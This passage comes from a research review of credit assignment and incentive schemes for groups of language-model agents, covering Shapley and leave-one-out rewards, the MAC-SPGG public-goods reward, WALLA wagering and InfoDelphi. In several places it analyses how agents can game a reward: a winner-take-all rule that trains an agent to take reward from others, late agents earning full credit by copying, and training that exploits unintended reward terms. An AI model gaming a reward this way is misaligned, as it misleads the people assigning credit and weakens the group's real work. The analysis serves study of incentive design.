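The group gains 1 bit from the flip and nothing from the copy, so the shared score and the leave-one-out contribution both give agents an incentive to report the flip and none to copy. Rewarding each turn's improvement doesn't teach the first agent to report its flip, just as a market scoring rule doesn't reward it for doing so. Rewarding agents by Shapley value would teach them to copy.

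Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways to leave an agent out during training: averaging over what it usually writes, or deleting it and running the system without it. They prove that Shapley rewards point in the right direction when computed by averaging. With deletion, as in the table, only the leave-one-out contribution is guaranteed to do so. When agents speak in sequence, deletion also requires rerunning every later agent that could have read the missing message.

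### When a contribution reward helps

If training on a shared reward already pushes agents in the right direction, a contribution reward can help only by reducing noise. Under a shared reward, training reinforces a bad message whenever the other agents happen to reach the correct answer anyway. Ben-Gal and Tong measured this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Agents built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered in parallel, and a router chose the one answer that was graded.

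Ben-Gal and Tong also examined a winner-take-all rule, which rewards only the agent whose answer the router chooses. Suppose two agents are both right and the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time. Agent 1 receives an average reward of 0.8, although the system would have been right without it. They prove that this rule trains an agent to increase its own expected reward, partly by taking rewards from the others.

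With three agents, the choice of reward made no clear difference. Over seven runs of 500 updates each, accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points under the shared reward and by 3.3 and 3.4 points under two contribution rewards. These differences are within the margin of error.

Contribution rewards did better with nine agents, because a shared reward then also depends on the luck of eight others. Before training, the contribution reward had about 9% as much noise as the shared reward, compared with 41% for three agents. In a test that Ben-Gal and Tong registered in advance, the agent with the contribution reward beat its counterpart with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Agents with the contribution reward could also learn in larger steps. At one learning rate, four of ten agents with the shared reward ended more than five points below their untrained accuracy, while none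 with the contribution reward did.

The contribution reward won 21 of 30 comparisons but was not clearly better than the winner-take-all rule. The router in this test chose at random, which removes the winner-take-all rule's bias. The agents also answered without seeing one another's answers, so the experiment doesn't test copying or the effect of speaking early.

### Running the group with one step missing

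To calculate an agent's leave-one-out contribution, the principal has to know what would have happened without that agent. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning What to Skip* that records of complete runs aren't enough to determine this in general, because the same records can occur whether a step is essential or useless.

One experiment used a five-step workflow with a planner, two solvers, a verifier and a summariser. It ran each task six times, once in full and once with each step removed in turn. Exact Shapley values would need runs of all 32 combinations of steps, including those too incomplete to produce an answer.

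Xu and colleagues used the results to train a small program, rather than the language models, to read the work so far and decide whether to skip the verifier or the summariser. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the program reduced token use by 25.1% on one mathematics test, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 66.4%. On two sets of 100 programming tasks, it reduced token use by 28.5% and 31.2%. The pass rate rose from 69% to 70% on one set and stayed at 63% on the other. The full workflow had therefore used many of its tokens on steps that did not improve accuracy or pass rates.

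The value of a step depended on what came before it. On the programming set with the 63% pass rate, always skipping the verifier lowered the rate to 61%, because in two tasks both solvers had written the same wrong code and the verifier had corrected it. A rule that skipped the verifier whenever the solvers agreed would have left those errors in place. The program avoided this by requiring both solvers' code to pass the available tests.

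Removing one step at a time can also mislead, as it does with duplicate reports. If the verifier and the summariser would each catch the same error, the error is still caught when either one is removed, so both appear worthless. The program is safe from this mistake because it never skips both, but a leave-one-out training reward based on the same runs would give neither step credit.

### A public-goods game with visible contributions

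Economists study free-riding with public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to something that everyone shares. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, turn this into a reward for language models that work in sequence. In their scheme, MAC-SPGG, each agent writes one output, and the last output is the group's answer. With n agents, agent i receives

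−ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C + γ(cᵢ/B)C,

minus a penalty P if the final score C is below the pass mark B. Here ℓᵢ is the cost of producing the agent's output, cᵢ is the score of that output, ρ sets the size of the shared reward, and γ sets the size of a bonus for the agent's own quality.

Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, there is a unique equilibrium in which every agent contributes and the task succeeds. Part of this follows directly from their assumptions. They assume that a language model always contributes something, and they require ρ/n to be larger than the cost of any further improvement in quality. In an ordinary public-goods game, the second condition alone would make contributing worthwhile, even without a bonus.

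The model also leaves out the main incentive for an agent that contributes late, which is to copy an earlier answer. It assumes that the effort behind an output depends only on its quality, so repeating a good answer takes as much effort as working it out. In practice, the scheme encourages good outputs, but an agent that copied the previous output would receive the same score, share and bonus as if it had worked out the answer itself, while using far fewer tokens.

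The experiments used three small models in a chain: SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with 8 billion each. Each agent saw either only the previous agent's output or all earlier outputs.

| | Programming (HumanEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, given worked examples | 72.6% | 70% | 92% |
| Majority vote | – | 71% | 84% |
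| MAC-SPGG, previous output visible | 67.1% | 75% | 95% |
| MAC-SPGG, all outputs visible | 73.8% | 69% | 93% |

Seeing more of the earlier work helped with programming but not with the other two tests.

Liang and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models. When SmolLM2, the weakest, went last, accuracy was between 44% and 56% on MMLU and between 61% and 72% on GSM8K. In every other order, accuracy was at least 69% on MMLU and 90% on GSM8K. SmolLM2 would often have done better to copy the answer it received. In one order it saw only Qwen3's output, and the chain scored 48% on MMLU, whereas Qwen3 alone scored at least 66%. The theory of sequential reporting assumes that a late agent with nothing to add can leave the group's answer unchanged, but SmolLM2 often failed to do so.

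These results are weak evidence about the reward itself. A chain of three Qwen3 models scored 77% on GSM8K without MAC-SPGG and 94% with it, but a single Qwen3 model scored 89% even without worked examples, so most of the improvement only recovered accuracy lost by using the chain. The comparison also switched the whole scheme on or off rather than testing the bonus separately. The preprint of *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used a different bonus, which depended on the square of the agent's own score rather than on the final score. The results in the two versions of the paper are identical, so it is unclear which bonus produced them.

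### Letting models bet on their own forecasts

A principal that receives several forecasts at once has to decide how much weight to give each one. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have each model state a forecast and a stake, and use the stakes as weights. Under their scheme, WALLA, an agent receives

stake × (its own score − the benchmark − k × stake),

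where the benchmark comes from the other agents' forecasts and stakes, and k is a constant that discourages large bets.

As with a single report under a market scoring rule, the agent can't change the amount subtracted from its score, so for any positive stake it does best to report its true belief. Its best stake is its expected advantage over the benchmark divided by 2k, or zero if it expects no advantage. With a quadratic score and Luo and colleagues' settings, the principal can lose at most 0.5 per question, however many agents take part.

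In Case A, an agent with a signal expects a score of 0.84 under these settings, and an agent that stays at 50% scores 0.75. The informed agent should stake 0.09 and the uninformed one nothing, so the combined forecast is the informed agent's 80%. But if both agents have a signal, neither expects to beat the other, and both should stake nothing. Even if they did bet, averaging their two 80% forecasts would give 80%, while the correct forecast is 94.1%. WALLA is designed to find the best-informed agent, and it can't add up separate evidence the way a market scoring rule can.

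Luo and colleagues left the language models unchanged and gave each one a small network that reads the model's internal state and sets the stake. After each question, the agent can work out from its own payout which stake would have been best, and training moves the network towards that stake.

In one experiment, eight copies of a medical model made forecasts, and one copy, chosen at random for each question, was given the abstract of a relevant paper. A simple average of the copies' forecasts was right 67.2% of the time. WALLA was right 87.1% of the time, almost the same as a copy that always had the abstract (87.6%). The networks had learned to detect when their model had useful evidence.

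The method did worse on BayesX, an artificial forecasting test, when many uninformed copies took part. The table shows how far the combined forecast was from the correct probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Number of copies | Simple average | WALLA | Central program that sees every model's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 41.1 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 48.7 | 12.6 | 1.8 |

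The informed copy always placed the largest stake, so the growing error came from the sum of many small stakes that should have been zero.

In theory, an agent that chooses its stake well never expects to lose money, but the trained networks did not achieve this. When four different models bet on medical exam questions, two made a profit and two made a loss. On MMLU, all four lost money on average, which would lead a profit-seeking agent to stop betting, though two of those losses were within the margin of error.

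All the agents in WALLA report at the same time, and the experimenters hand out the evidence, so the experiments don't test copying or the decision to search for evidence. If agents reported in sequence, a copier that matched the finder's forecast and staked any amount would raise the benchmark and reduce the finder's payout.

### Giving agents different evidence

Groups can also do better without any payment if their members start with different information. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* with a system called InfoDelphi, which gives all three agents the more relevant half of a set of documents and divides the rest among them. Each agent makes a forecast, reads the others' reasons and the documents they cite, and forecasts again. The agents never see one another's probabilities.

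The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on two sets of yes-or-no questions about real events, 250 from PolyGym and 231 from FutureX. The table gives Brier scores (the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better) before a final statistical correction.

| What the agents read and share | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, reasons and probabilities shared | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
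| Same documents, only reasons shared | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Divided documents, only reasons shared (InfoDelphi) | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

Dividing the documents produced most of the improvement on FutureX, where hiding the probabilities made almost no difference. On PolyGym, hiding the probabilities produced nearly the whole improvement and dividing the documents added almost nothing, so Li and colleagues are right to attribute most of the improvement to dividing the documents only for FutureX. The group that shared everything did worse on PolyGym than a forecaster who gave every question a 23.2% chance, the share of questions that resolved "yes", and who would have scored 0.1782.

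The discussion itself contributed less. With divided documents, forecasts scored 0.1698 on PolyGym after one round and 0.1647 after the second, an improvement within the margin of error.

When all the agents had the same documents and saw one another's probabilities, their disagreement fell by about three-quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. For the principal, this amounts to copying, because three matching forecasts were worth little more than one. Under market scoring rules, each agent sees the current forecast before reporting, whereas InfoDelphi hides it. In theory, an agent uses that forecast to work out what others know, but the PolyGym result suggests that a language model may simply move its own forecast towards it.

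### Do models respond to payment as the theory assumes?

The theory of early information assumes that an agent considers its payment when deciding whether to search, when to report and whether to copy. The next table shows how much of this behavior each study covers.

| Study | What the reward adjusts | Order of speaking | Cost of effort | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The language model | Fixed | None | Measured through influence |
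| Ben-Gal and Tong | The language models | Simultaneous | None | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | A program that skips steps | Fixed | Tokens counted | Shared errors examined |
| Liang and colleagues | Each model's generation settings | Six orders compared | Part of the reward | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues | Each model's stake | Simultaneous | None | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing | Simultaneous rounds | None | Measured through disagreement |

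None of the six studies lets an agent choose between spending resources to gather evidence and waiting to read another agent's evidence. The studies also don't let agents decide when to speak, so they can't show whether a reward makes agents report early.

The experiments show that training responds to the reward as the developer wrote it, including parts that nobody intended as an incentive. The planner and solver in ReMA had no incentive to save effort, but a division in the reward formula helped make one of them nearly useless. Training can also fail to reach the behaviour that theory identifies as best. Ben-Gal and Tong's shared reward pushed training in the right direction on average, but with nine agents its noise sometimes left them performing worse than before training. WALLA's networks learned roughly when to bet but still lost money.

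There is less evidence on models that only read about a payment. The market-making tests used prompts with no profits at stake, and the agents in the monoculture study followed a fixed betting formula. In Malenfant's game, where models faced explicit costs and benefits, self-interest predicted the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol but not Fable 5.
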